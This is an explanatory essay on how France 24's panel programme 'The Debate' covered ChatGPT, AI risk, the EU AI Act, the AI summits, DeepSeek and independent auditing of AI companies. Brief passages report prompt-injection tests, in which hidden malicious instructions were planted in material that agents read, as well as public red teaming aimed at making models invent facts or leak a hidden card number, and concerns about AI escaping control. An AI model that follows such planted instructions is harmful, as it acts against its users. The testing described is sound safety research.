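# France 24's "The Debate" on ChatGPT, AI risk and the AI summits

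## How the programme works and the events it discussed

*The Debate* is the current affairs panel programme on the English channel of France 24, the French state's international news broadcaster, which also runs channels in French, Arabic and Spanish. According to the programme's podcast notes, four guests argue live about "the topic of the day". It airs Monday to Thursday at 7:10 pm Paris time, and François Picard is the main presenter. Most editions last between 42 and 48 minutes. They are also available on France 24's website and Dailymotion, and as an audio podcast on Apple Podcasts, TuneIn and similar services.

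The programme debates the "topic of the day", so it gives artificial intelligence three quarters of an hour when an event has pushed the subject into the headlines, and that event then shapes the questions. France 24's podcast feed carries nearly sixty editions between 18 October 2023 and 26 February 2024. Nearly half dealt with the war in Gaza or its effects abroad, and two dealt mainly with AI. On 1 and 2 November 2023, while the British government held the first international summit on AI safety, Picard's team discussed Latin American reactions to the bombing of Gaza and then Iran's aims. None of the twenty editions that France 24 listed from 1 April to 6 May 2024 was mainly about AI.

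### The episode of 10 February 2025

The fullest example is France 24's *Too fast to process?* (2025), which aired on the first day of the AI summit in Paris. The timings below come from the video's automatic transcript, so they are accurate to within a few seconds.

Picard's opening monologue lasts until 1:41. It begins with a summer job in 1986, when Picard typed citizens' names into the first computer network of the school board in Boulogne-Billancourt, a suburb of Paris. Picard then turns to the summit and asks whether AI has "spun so far beyond our control" that common rules would come too late, how other countries can defend their privacy and their minerals, and what to do about a digital economy that concentrates wealth in so few hands. The last question, whether the technology is evolving faster than humanity can process it, gives the episode its title. Before any guest speaks, Picard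 has assumed that AI is advancing very fast and that Silicon Valley is in front, which leaves the panel to discuss what anyone can do about it.

Picard introduces the four guests in the next minute. Peter O'Brien, who presents France 24's technology programme Tech 24, joins live from the summit. Thierry Coulhon, a mathematician and former adviser to President Emmanuel Macron, heads the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, a group of engineering schools. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist, runs Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Jeremy Kahn covers AI for *Fortune* magazine and wrote the book *Mastering AI*.

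The first round is short and very general. Picard asks Chowdhury what AI means, Coulhon whether the public should worry, and Kahn about "disruption", a word Macron had just used in a speech. Kahn's answer takes 29 seconds. A guest can still reject the host's premise. When Picard asks whether AI changes us as humans, Chowdhury says it does not, and points out that Shakespeare still means something to people who live with electricity.

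A taped report by Eliza Herbert, from 6:23 to 8:19, covers faked images of politicians, chatbots that spread rumours during elections, the automation of jobs in retail and customer service, fraudsters' use of cloned voices, the threat to artists' income, military drones and surveillance, discrimination, leaks of private data and the systems' energy use. It mentions no benefits and leaves out the danger that had dominated the argument in 2023, that people might lose control of the systems altogether. Back in the studio, Picard joked that the show could have been called "What Could Possibly Go Wrong?" and turned to O'Brien. Nobody had to say which of these dangers were serious and which were remote, so the list went undisputed.

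O'Brien returned to the summit, where Macron had announced 109 billion euros of investment. Some attendees felt that the focus on investment had come at the expense of safety. The programme then showed a clip of Macron (11:15), lasting less than half a minute, from an interview recorded for French television and journalists from India. In it, he complained that a small group of mostly private interests controlled tools on which billions of people rely. Picard told viewers that Macron meant the United States. That reading is plausible, though Macron did not name the country, and it shifted the subject from private power to American power. O'Brien accepted it and talked about the speech that US Vice-President J.D. Vance was to give the next day.

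The second recorded item, from about 13:30 to 14:53, is O'Brien's interview with Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology. O'Brien asked sharp questions, including whether the summit had been too much about investment and too much about the French, and whether Vance would "throw a grenade". Virkkunen's replies were brief and careful, and the panellists could not press her because the interview was recorded. She mentioned the GDPR, which Picard then loosely explained as European rules on "tech transparency". The General Data Protection Regulation is a law on how organisations may use personal data.

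All this material took up a lot of the studio guests' time. Between 5:58 and 15:38, almost a quarter of the programme, Chowdhury spoke for about forty seconds and the other two guests not at all. After that there were no more recorded items, and Picard led a 25-minute discussion that covered national AI companies, the checking of models, energy, language, copyright and the future of writing. Over the whole episode, Chowdhury spoke for nearly seven minutes, Kahn for about six and a half and Coulhon for just under six. O'Brien spoke for more than seven and a half, not counting the interview.

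Six minutes split into eight or nine turns gives a guest time to state a position and a reason, but rarely leaves time for an objection and a reply. The guests also addressed most of their answers to Picard rather than to each other. One of the few open disagreements came after 37 minutes, when Kahn doubted Chowdhury's claim that no AI will ever write as well as a journalist. Picard closed by asking O'Brien "very briefly" whether the first day had been the easy part. O'Brien spent a minute on the politics of the second day, and the programme ended at 42:24 without a vote or a verdict.

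### The episodes on AI

Picard is listed first in the credits of the 2025 and 2026 editions about AI, but the credits for December 2023 list only other producers.

- 2023, after the open letter calling for a pause: *Too late to regulate? Alarm over phenomenal rise of artificial intelligence*, 44 minutes.
- 19 December 2023: *2024, year of the deepfake? Artificial intelligence and the changing face of politics*, 44 minutes, on faked content and the coming elections in Europe, India and the United States.
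- 29 December 2023: *Turning point for humanity? Artificial intelligence goes mainstream*, 48 minutes, a look back at the year, dated to a Friday, outside the usual schedule.
- 28 January 2025: *Panic in Silicon Valley? China's DeepSeek challenges US supremacy over AI*, 45 minutes. The guests were the technology entrepreneur Tariq Krim, Yaroslav Azhnyuk of the company The Fourth Law, André Loesekrug-Pietri of the Joint European Disruptive Initiative, and O'Brien.
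- 10 February 2025: *Too fast to process? The global challenges of artificial intelligence*, 42 minutes, with Coulhon, Chowdhury, Kahn and O'Brien.
- 12 November 2025: *AI's insatiable appetite for cash, energy and data: Bubble ahead?*, 45 minutes, with the cybersecurity expert Rayna Stamboliyska, Tanya Perelmuter of the Fondation Abeona, the solicitor Simon McGarr and Leïla Mörch of Maresquier Partners.
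- Late April 2026: *Musk vs Altman: Beyond battle of egos, who gets final say on AI?*, 43 minutes, on Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a commercial company.
- Mid-June 2026: *At the mercy of Silicon Valley? Europe exposed by Trump AI export ban*, 42 minutes, after the American government gave the company Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign access to its latest models.

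In 2023 the titles were about what AI would do to humanity and to elections. From 2025 they were more often about who owns the technology, who pays for it and what happens to countries that have to buy it from others.

### The events behind the episodes

The San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In *Chat-GPT is the tree that hides the forest*, legal scholars Claire Boine and Céline Castets-Renard described it as a free and updated version of GPT-3, a text-generating system available since 2020. Specialists therefore already knew the underlying technique, but now anyone could try it, and more than a million people had done so by December. According to Boine and Castets-Renard, the debate moved out of technology circles with that release.

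In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the pause letter, signed by well-known researchers and Musk. It asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and to use the time to agree on shared safety rules. If the laboratories would not stop, it asked governments to make them. Mucem's *Mystical AI, ethical AI?*, the museum's announcement of a public discussion in Marseille, mentions a thousand experts behind the call. The European Commission opposed the idea. In *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a statement made that June as commissioner for the internal market, Thierry Breton said that it was not the time "to press the pause button" and argued that regulation would give start-ups the legal certainty they needed.

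The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no pause, law or institution. The Center, an American nonprofit, explained that it wanted to open up discussion and publicise how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The statement's brevity helped attract signatories who would not have agreed on a policy. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

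The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and imposes few or no duties on the rest. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023, according to the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2023). Governments and Parliament reached a deal that December, and the law entered into force in August 2024. The first bans took effect on 2 February 2025, eight days before the Paris episode. At an event reported in the ANU School of Cybernetics' *How do governments fit into the AI brew?* (2024), a speaker said that most existing systems fell into the limited or minimal risk classes, although large language models such as ChatGPT might change that. The speaker also said that France and Germany worried that heavy rules would make it harder for companies such as the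 French developer Mistral AI to raise capital.

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration there that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety promises. The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, which France hosted with India, had a wider agenda, and "action" replaced "safety" in its name. About sixty countries signed a declaration calling for inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

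### Who is heard on AI in the French media

A panel programme chooses whose views to air, and some research has examined whose views on AI the French public heard before ChatGPT. For *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, Panos Tsimpoukis collected 13,795 articles from nine national newspapers, published between January 2012 and June 2022, along with about 3.6 million posts on X and 63,000 on Facebook. One computer program sorted the passages into themes by which words tended to occur together. A second identified the people and organisations named in the newspapers and grouped those that often appeared in the same articles.

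The names in the newspaper coverage from 2016 to 2019 fell into four main groups: large technology companies, French and European politicians and institutions, car manufacturers, and the defence and aerospace industry. A small fifth group included the newspaper *L'Humanité*, the Communist Party, the trade union CGT and the national ethics committee. Coverage jumped in 2018, when Macron announced a national AI strategy. Almost 23% of the newspaper material from 2016 to 2019 concerned government announcements, conferences and money for start-ups. After 2020 the coverage split along political lines, with papers on the left and centre-left writing more about facial recognition, civil liberties and regulation, and papers on the right writing more about the economy and innovation. Tsimpoukis found no distinct theme on the environmental impact of AI in any period.

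The study covers newspapers and social media, not television, and its newspaper sample ends five months before ChatGPT's release. It also counts names, which measures who is talked about, not who gets to talk. In the three 2025 episodes of *The Debate* listed above, most of the questions were about Macron, Vance and Silicon Valley, but none of the guests came from a large American technology company, and in the February episode the politicians appeared only on tape. The programme did depart from the older pattern on the environment in February 2025, when Picard spent nearly four minutes on the electricity that data centres use.

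## The 2023 episodes on ChatGPT and losing control of AI

The first of the three known 2023 editions on AI is *Too late to regulate?*, which France 24's podcast feed dates to 30 March. The feed sometimes dates an edition a day late, but this date is almost certainly right because the 29 March programme was about Joe Biden and Benjamin Netanyahu. No transcript or guest list has been found for any of the three editions. Only the substance of their opening monologues is available, which includes the programme's questions but none of the panel's answers.

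### The March episode: social media, the race and the stories

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the pause letter became news two weeks later. Manila Bulletin's *Musk and experts call for halt in 'giant AI experiments'* (2023), a dispatch from Paris, reports that the new model prompted the letter and that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it alongside Musk. The programme covered the subject the next day.

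The presenter began by admitting that "maybe we are not as smart as we think we are." People had expected technology to free them from menial tasks and open up knowledge to everyone, the presenter said. They had marvelled at being able to reach anyone at any moment, and had even fallen for the idea that each of them was a brand with a worldwide audience. After these remarks on the internet and social media, the presenter called AI "an even bigger threat" than the tricks that the digital age already played on the mind. The presenter then turned to the race between Microsoft and Google, said that AI was advancing faster than predicted while oversight lagged behind, and ended by worrying that machines could write the stories that hold human groups together.

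The comparison with social media is good evidence that governments act late, because Facebook was nearly twenty years old before the European Union had a general law on how large platforms handle illegal content. It is weaker evidence that people might lose control of AI. The programs that choose what appears in a feed mostly did what their owners built them to do, which was hold users' attention. The harm came from the owners' aims and from side effects they tolerated.

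The race was easy to document that spring. By January 2023 more than 100 million people were using ChatGPT (Murray, 2023). In February Microsoft's chatbot produced messages urging a technology journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations, a precaution it could have taken before the launch. Google opened its rival, Bard, to its first public users on 21 March. A company that waits to finish its tests may lose customers to one that does not, so each has a reason to release early even if all of them would prefer to go slower. The signatories of the pause letter had this problem in mind when they complained of an "out-of-control race" and asked all the laboratories to stop at once.

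The worry about stories closely resembles an argument that the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the pause letter, had published with two co-authors in the *New York Times* on 24 March. Harari argues that large numbers of strangers can cooperate because they believe in the same things, such as a religion, a currency, a nation or a body of law. People create these things and pass them on in language. Until recently only humans could produce fluent language, so every story that bound a society together had a human author. A machine that writes well could therefore change what people believe and how they live together, even without a body or any ability to act in the physical world.

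This fear about persuasion differs from the fear of losing control. A system under full human control could do the damage if a government or a company used it to flood a country with propaganda. Losing control means that a system acts in ways its makers did not intend and cannot stop. The letter's signatories feared this too, and Murray quotes their description of digital minds that not even their creators can "understand, predict, or reliably control". Labels on artificial content and rules for platforms might limit propaganda, but they would do nothing about a system that escapes its developers' control.

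Some readers of the letter thought the signatories were in too much of a hurry. The American lawyer Ralph Losey reprinted the text on the day it made the news and declined to sign. In the introduction to that reprint, *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* (Losey, 2023), he called the proposal premature because GPT-4 was still immature and needed more development to be useful. He admitted that this could be wrong but preferred to "err on the side of innovation". The disagreement is about which mistake would be harder to undo. The six-month pause, which no major laboratory carried out, would have postponed some benefits, while the signatories feared harms that nobody could reverse.

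### Between the episodes: the extinction statement, Bletchley and OpenAI

France 24's feed begins on 21 February 2023 and has a gap from 5 April to 19 June, so *The Debate* may have discussed ChatGPT's first weeks, or the extinction statement of 30 May, in editions missing from the feed. France 24 also ran separate items, including six minutes on ChatGPT's appeal to cybercriminals, an eight-minute interview with people who wrote the pause letter, and a report of less than two minutes on the extinction statement.

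The autumn is better documented. *The Debate* kept covering the war in Gaza during the Bletchley summit, but a separate France 24 news report from the summit described Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's plan for a global advisory board on AI. The board would be modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Sunak argued that no serious strategy could leave out any of the leading AI powers. The report also mentioned critics who wanted less attention to future threats to humanity's existence and more to the harm that AI was already doing to jobs and civil society. Although the summit was about the most extreme dangers, the only expert in the report spoke about misinformation and its effect on public opinion.

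Two weeks later OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Associated Press called his exit sudden and mostly unexplained in Fortune's *Why Sam Altman’s removal—and reinstatement—as OpenAI CEO actually matters* (2023). Most of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman had the job back within five days. That week *The Debate* discussed Argentina's new president and the negotiations over hostages in Gaza.

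The channel did ask Dragoş Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, about the crisis in a live interview that was apparently not part of the programme. In France 24's *AI requires broad 'oversight, safeguards because of impact and versatility they have'*, Tudorache refused to guess at the board's motives but said the crisis showed why models such as ChatGPT needed outside oversight. Asked how worried people should be without a binding law, he said that recent international talks had concentrated on existential threats, while people already encountered AI at the bank, the insurance company, the hospital and their children's school, where it could discriminate against them. Both kinds of risk can be real, but politicians and television producers have limited time to give them.

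### The December episodes: elections, livelihoods and alienation

The deepfake episode of 19 December returned to persuasion, with a narrower focus. The European Commission had just opened its first proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the European law on online platforms, against Musk's social network X over illegal posts and disinformation. The discussion moved from that case to whether faked images and recordings would swing the 2024 elections. It also covered whether the AI Act's requirement to label realistic artificial content would be enough, and whether citizens would demand answers or trust what appeared in their timelines.

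Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined 78 uses of AI in the 2024 election campaigns and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that much of the deceptive material would have been cheap to make without AI. The evidence does not support the idea that deepfakes decided the elections, but it does not rule out an effect in a close race, and a collection of known cases leaves out the fakes that nobody noticed.

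*Turning point for humanity?*, ten days later, covered the whole year and is the longest edition in the feed. The presenter opened with the "innocuous tweet" in which Altman had announced ChatGPT thirteen months earlier, and with the rush to try it in the first five days. Decades of discussion about the theoretical dangers of powerful AI, the presenter said, had then given way to a race for the market, with the parent companies of Google and Facebook trying to match Microsoft's investment of 13 billion dollars. After recounting Altman's dismissal and return, the presenter moved on from this "Silicon Valley soap opera" to the "bigger question" of whether 2023 would be a tipping point for humanity, and in which direction.

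That account of the year is only partly right, because discussion of the dangers grew while the companies raced. European negotiators had agreed on the AI Act three weeks before the broadcast, and Tudorache told France 24 that the discussion of existential threats after ChatGPT had helped win governments' support for safety rules. The monologue leaves out the pause letter, the extinction statement and Bletchley.

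It also moves on from the boardroom crisis too quickly. OpenAI's founders had put a nonprofit board in charge so that the company's mission would come before its investors' profits. The directors used their strongest power by dismissing the chief executive, but could not uphold the decision against opposition from the staff and the largest investor. The public never got a full explanation, so it would be wrong to treat the dismissal as a clear contest between safety and profit. Still, the crisis showed how hard it can be to control an AI company, which is a more immediate problem than controlling a machine that has escaped its makers.

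The remaining questions were whether AI would save lives or destroy them, whether it would create new livelihoods or "make us all redundant", and whether machines had already changed the way people think. The first is very broad, since AI can cause deaths through a wrong diagnosis, a weapon or a catastrophe that kills everyone, and these call for different precautions. The question about work is more definite. The last question was about alienation, with online dating and algorithms that cater to people's tastes as the examples. This worry does not depend on AI becoming any more capable, and if it is justified, the damage began years before ChatGPT.

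The pause letter raised most of the monologues' concerns. Its signatories asked whether machines should fill information channels with propaganda, whether people should automate all jobs, even the fulfilling ones, and whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. They also objected to how fast the laboratories were moving. They did not mention loneliness or alienation, which came from the programme's earlier criticism of social media. The extinction statement overlaps with the monologues far less. It leaves out jobs, propaganda and competition between companies, and it does not explain how AI might cause extinction. Its closest match in the monologues is the question about saving or destroying lives.

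### Were the forecasts too slow, and was the law too late?

The claim that AI was advancing faster than predicted has held up well. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, an American research group called the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that by 2025 an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest mathematics competition for school pupils. The specialists gave 8.6%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard, each solving five of the six problems. Both groups had also thought it less likely than not that AI would reach the scores it did by mid-2025 on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

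These results measure progress on problems with checkable answers. They do not show that AI will escape control. A forecaster could be badly wrong about the speed of progress but right about the danger, or the reverse. However, the results weaken one common reason for delaying rules, the belief that there will be plenty of time.

The deepfake episode went further on the law than the March one, with the claim that "regulators will always be one step behind innovators". The AI Act shows how this happens. The Commission proposed the law in 2021. In 2022 the member states' governments agreed on a position that, Tudorache told France 24, contained nothing about foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. Parliament added obligations for them in June 2023. In November, with less than three weeks left to reach a deal, France, Germany and Italy proposed that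 the developers regulate themselves through pledges and codes of conduct. The interviewer gave the argument for this proposal, that American companies already controlled most of the market and strict rules would keep European ones small. Tudorache replied that transparency and accountability were a bare minimum and would not stop companies from growing.

The technology did overtake the first draft, but governments that wanted weaker rules caused some of the later delay. The obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, 28 months after the programme had asked whether it was too late to regulate. It had not been too late to pass a law, but the obligations came a generation of models after the one that had caused the alarm. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after they took effect.

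The complaint continued after the AI Act's first deadlines had passed. As leaders gathered for the Paris summit, experts were again asking for regulation to keep AI from escaping human control, according to Nukta's *Experts call for regulation to avoid 'loss of control' over AI* (2025). In July 2026 the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, told a meeting of governments in Geneva that AI was advancing faster than governments, regulators and even developers could manage its risks, as Nairametrics' *UN chief warns AI is advancing faster than governments can regulate* (2026) reported. Guterres was arguing for coordinated global rules, so he had good reason to stress the gap. The date of the meeting is better evidence of the delay than his speech, because it was the first of its kind at government level and took place more than three years after the March episode.

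## Who should make the rules and check the companies

France 24's panel on 10 February 2025 began its discussion of rules with Macron's search for investors. Peter O'Brien, the presenter of Tech 24, told the panel from the summit that this search had "absorbed this entire first day". He said the president was playing "the best hits of the start-up nation", referring to the "start-up nation" slogan from Macron's early days in office. O'Brien added that Macron also supported the AI Act and wanted global regulation, and that when an interviewer asked him the evening before whether AI was a threat to democracy, Macron hesitated and then said yes.

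The 109 billion euros consisted of promises by companies and a foreign state to build things, and Macron had no power to enforce them. In another live report for France 24 that day, O'Brien said the sum would be significant "if it does materialize". The United Arab Emirates had announced between 30 and 50 billion for one data centre, and Brookfield, a Canadian investment manager, 20 billion for another in the north of France. The details of the rest were still to come. O'Brien said the total was more than 20 times larger than the 400 million that Macron had announced at a trade fair in 2024, but it was more than 270 times larger. Frédéric Pascal, who directs an AI institute at Paris-Saclay University, explained in France 24's *EU AI Act is first step in regulation of AI* (2025) that most of the money was to pay for computing.

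Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence said that governments everywhere were turning from safety to innovation. There is a lot of money to be made, and powerful companies press governments to take their side. Chowdhury added that even people who study AI's harms do not want to abolish it and would like it to improve lives. The commercial explanation fits Paris better, because a president waiting for investors to sign has a good reason not to announce rules that might scare them off.

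### What happened on the second day

O'Brien warned viewers not to trust anyone who claimed to know what Vance would say. In his speech, Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, complained about the cost of complying with European law, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its companies. He also told governments to be suspicious when a large, established company asks for safety rules, because such rules may protect it from competitors.

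O'Brien was right that the declaration's talk of "inclusivity" and "sustainability" was not what Washington wanted to hear. His description of the dispute as "the U.S. against the world" was less accurate, since the United Kingdom did not sign either, though China and India did. The U.S. objected to rules, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and said too little about national security. The complaint about security was close to the one O'Brien had heard from people at the summit.

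The summit produced some practical projects, including a foundation for AI in the public interest with an initial $400 million, and a group that makes free software to protect children online. AI for Good, a United Nations platform, described the approach to security as "tools not rules" in its report on the event. Companies may choose whether to use a tool, and nothing that governments signed in Paris obliged a developer to test a model or delay its release.

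### Whether Europe must build AI to have a say in it

Three weeks before the summit, after Trump had announced the American data-centre project Stargate, *The Debate* episode *Can Europe rise to the challenge?* (France 24, 2025) presented Europe's choice as finding its own path or following "the lead of the planet's most powerful nation". The panel included an energy consultant, a cybersecurity expert, a researcher and the channel's business editor.

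Thierry Coulhon, the president of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, said on 10 February that he thought Europe could find the right balance between innovation and regulation, because it had a model that protected citizens and it also wanted to innovate. He and Picard agreed that Europe should not be merely "the referee in a football match" between China and the United States, and Coulhon said the only way to avoid that was to be "an actor". He said that France and Europe, for once, had not missed their chance. He also wanted universities to train people to be critical of AI, and he asked for more attention to its benefits in biology, chemistry and cancer diagnosis.

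Coulhon did not explain why Europe needs its own AI companies to regulate AI. Its record on data protection suggests that it may not need them. The European Union has few large internet companies, yet American ones follow its privacy law because they want to sell to about 450 million people. Having AI companies at home can even weaken regulation, as it did in 2023 when France, Germany and Italy pushed for self-regulation partly to protect companies such as Mistral.

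Coulhon's case is stronger on supply, as the American export ban of June 2026 showed. A government can fine a foreign company for breaking its rules, but fines cannot make the company stay. France 24's *At the mercy of Silicon Valley?* (2026) discussed the ban on the day that Macron met technology executives at the G7 summit in the French Alps. In its programme description, France 24 mentioned that the bank BNP Paribas had recently announced a security partnership with Anthropic, and asked whether "a stroke of the pen" in Washington could expose the rest of the world to hackers. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, reached the same conclusion as Coulhon at a conference that Euronews (2026) covered. He said that rules can change overnight and that sovereignty means still being able to act when they do.

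Macron's own, more modest response was to seek European access to the best American models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). The French government also released another 655 million euros for AI that week. In a discussion on the French parliamentary channel, Public Sénat's *IA : La France a-t-elle les moyens de rattraper son retard ?* (2026), participants were still asking whether Mistral could become a world giant.

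Jeremy Kahn, *Fortune*'s AI reporter, had given reasons to doubt this in the February programme. He praised Mistral's founders and models, but said the company had not built anything as big as OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. He said the next level of ability might require enormous data centres, and it was not clear that Mistral could raise the money. In September 2025 Mistral raised 1.7 billion euros, most of it from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. This was a very large sum for a European start-up, but less than 1% of the 500 billion dollars that Stargate's backers had promised.

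Europe, meanwhile, was loosening its rules. Al Jazeera's *Can simplifying AI rules in Europe create competition for US and China?* reported that France said during the summit that it was time to simplify them. The same week, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due in August 2026. Companies that make software for screening job applicants would have until December 2027, and makers of regulated products containing AI, such as medical devices, until August 2028. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. This was true, but the delay also suited the governments and companies that had already wanted one.

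### DeepSeek, Mistral and open models

Kahn saw one way around the problem of money in the work of DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up. Two weeks before the programme, DeepSeek had shaken the stock market with R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. DeepSeek let anyone download R1, which did about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. Kahn said R1 showed that a smaller model could reason much like the very big ones. DeepSeek had also published a lot about its methods, so Mistral could study them and borrow what was useful.

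The idea that others could learn from DeepSeek has held up better than the description of R1 as small. R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and was several times larger than anything Mistral had released. It was cheap to run for its size because it uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each piece of text. DeepSeek also released much smaller versions, and Kahn may have had those in mind.

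Picard asked whether a model that anyone can download needs to be banned. Italy's data protection authority had blocked DeepSeek's service at the end of January, after the company claimed that European law did not apply to it. Macron was against a ban for now. When O'Brien asked the Commission's Henna Virkkunen whether Italy had been right, she said only that every company operating in the European Union had to respect its rules. She admitted that national authorities applied the data protection law differently and that a single European approach would be better.

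Kahn's answer distinguished DeepSeek's model from its service. A company can run a copy of the model on its own computers without sending its questions and documents elsewhere. Someone who uses the phone app sends that material to a server in China, where the Chinese government might be able to access it. Kahn also mentioned a possible link between the service and China Telecom, but the security researchers whose findings had made the news that week had found code pointing to another state company, China Mobile.

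This distinction is useful to anyone deciding what to ban, and it was the programme's clearest explanation. But Kahn went too far in saying that a company running the model itself faced "very little risk to privacy or security". Keeping data on the company's own computers does not change how the model behaves. In September 2025 the American government's AI testing centre ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers, the arrangement Kahn was describing. It tested them as agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email, by hiding malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on leading American models. The centre may not be impartial, because it belongs to a government that is competing with China.

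Chowdhury defended open models on economic grounds. She argued that large models cost so much to build that the market tends towards a monopoly or a handful of firms, and that a model anyone can download gives small companies a chance. She told viewers to look at who says open source is bad and "how they might benefit from it". Coulhon agreed, and was pleased that IBM and Meta had understood that open source helps competition and so supported it.

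Vance made almost the same point about established companies the next day, as an argument against safety rules. It is sensible to ask what a company gains from its position, but the question applies to everyone, including Meta. Open models helped Meta by weakening rivals that sold access to theirs, and in July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A company's motive also does not settle whether its argument is right. The main safety objection to open models is that nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, and that users can train away its refusals to help with dangerous requests. None of the guests raised this. The case for openness is strong as long as the models cannot do very serious harm, and it gets weaker as they improve.

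### Companies that grade their own tests

Chowdhury's main complaint was that the owners of the models write their own tests, grade them, and then tell the world how well they did. She gave the excitement about DeepSeek as an example. People compared it with OpenAI's models on medical and legal exams, physics and coding, but hardly anyone asked whether it might discriminate or could withstand a cyberattack. The headline results in DeepSeek's own paper on R1 were in mathematics, coding and science, which supports her point.

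Picard asked whose job it was to hold the companies to account. Chowdhury wanted government, civil society groups and technical organisations to be involved, and above all independent auditors who examine AI systems as accountants examine a company's books. Her nonprofit practises public red teaming, in which ordinary people try to make a model fail. At a hackers' convention in Las Vegas in August 2023, she and other organisers had more than 2,200 people test eight companies' models with tasks such as getting a model to invent facts or reveal a hidden credit card number. A crowd like that can find failures that a company's own engineers would not think to look for. But the companies took part voluntarily, and one that expects embarrassing results can stay away.

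Her third remedy was a "safe harbor", a legal promise that nobody will sue researchers for testing a system in good faith. The American authorities already say they will not prosecute people who look for security holes in software in order to get them fixed, but AI researchers have less protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) points out that the companies' terms of use forbid some of the tests researchers need to run, so researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. A safe harbor would remove those risks, but it would not let anyone see a model before its release or examine its training data, because outside researchers can test only what the public can use.

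Picard asked whether such people could take on Silicon Valley. "We can try," Chowdhury said.

By late 2026 outsiders had more access than that answer suggested. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, but kept the right to remove confidential information and to ask for delays in publication. Outsiders now see far more than they could in 2025, but they still depend on the companies' permission. METR mainly studies whether models could do dangerous things or escape control. Chowdhury had asked about discrimination, which these arrangements do little to check.

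Abeba Birhane, who founded the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, said in an interview on France 24 the same day that it makes no sense to hold an AI system accountable. People choose the data, build the system and decide to sell it, so she argued that the law should apply to them. She did not trust companies' promises, and cited Meta's recent decision to drop some of its safeguards and Google's to abandon its pledge not to use AI for weapons.

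### Washington and the American states

Picard believed that the American government's role was over "for four years, at least", and Chowdhury thought he was probably right. O'Brien had already described Trump's cancellation of Joe Biden's order on AI safety. He also said that Trump had fired the head of the American AI Safety Institute, although its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her own departure a few days earlier. In June 2025 the government removed "safety" from the institute's name.

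Kahn did not expect federal rules any time soon either, but thought the states could make some rules themselves. California's governor had vetoed one bill, but legislators were going to try again, and Colorado had legislation too. Companies dislike state laws because they would rather follow one national rule than fifty. That preference also gives a large state power over them, because it is often easier to change a product for everyone than to make a separate version for California. Kahn gave the example of an Illinois law on biometric data, such as face and fingerprint scans, which had affected companies across the country.

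Kahn did not mention that the Illinois law lets individuals sue for at least 1,000 dollars per violation. A company that breaks the law therefore risks claims from millions of its users as well as action by a prosecutor. Facebook paid 650 million dollars to settle one case over its recognition of faces in photographs.

California passed its second attempt at an AI safety law in September 2025. The largest developers must publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek fines of up to a million dollars per violation, but unlike in Illinois, members of the public cannot sue under the law. The bill the governor vetoed in 2024 would also have required yearly independent audits, which the new law does not. Kahn was right that California would act, but the legislators left out the remedy Chowdhury wanted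 most.

Colorado's law is closer to her concerns. It requires companies to take reasonable care that AI does not discriminate when it helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. In August 2025, the state's legislators postponed its start by five months, to the end of June 2026.

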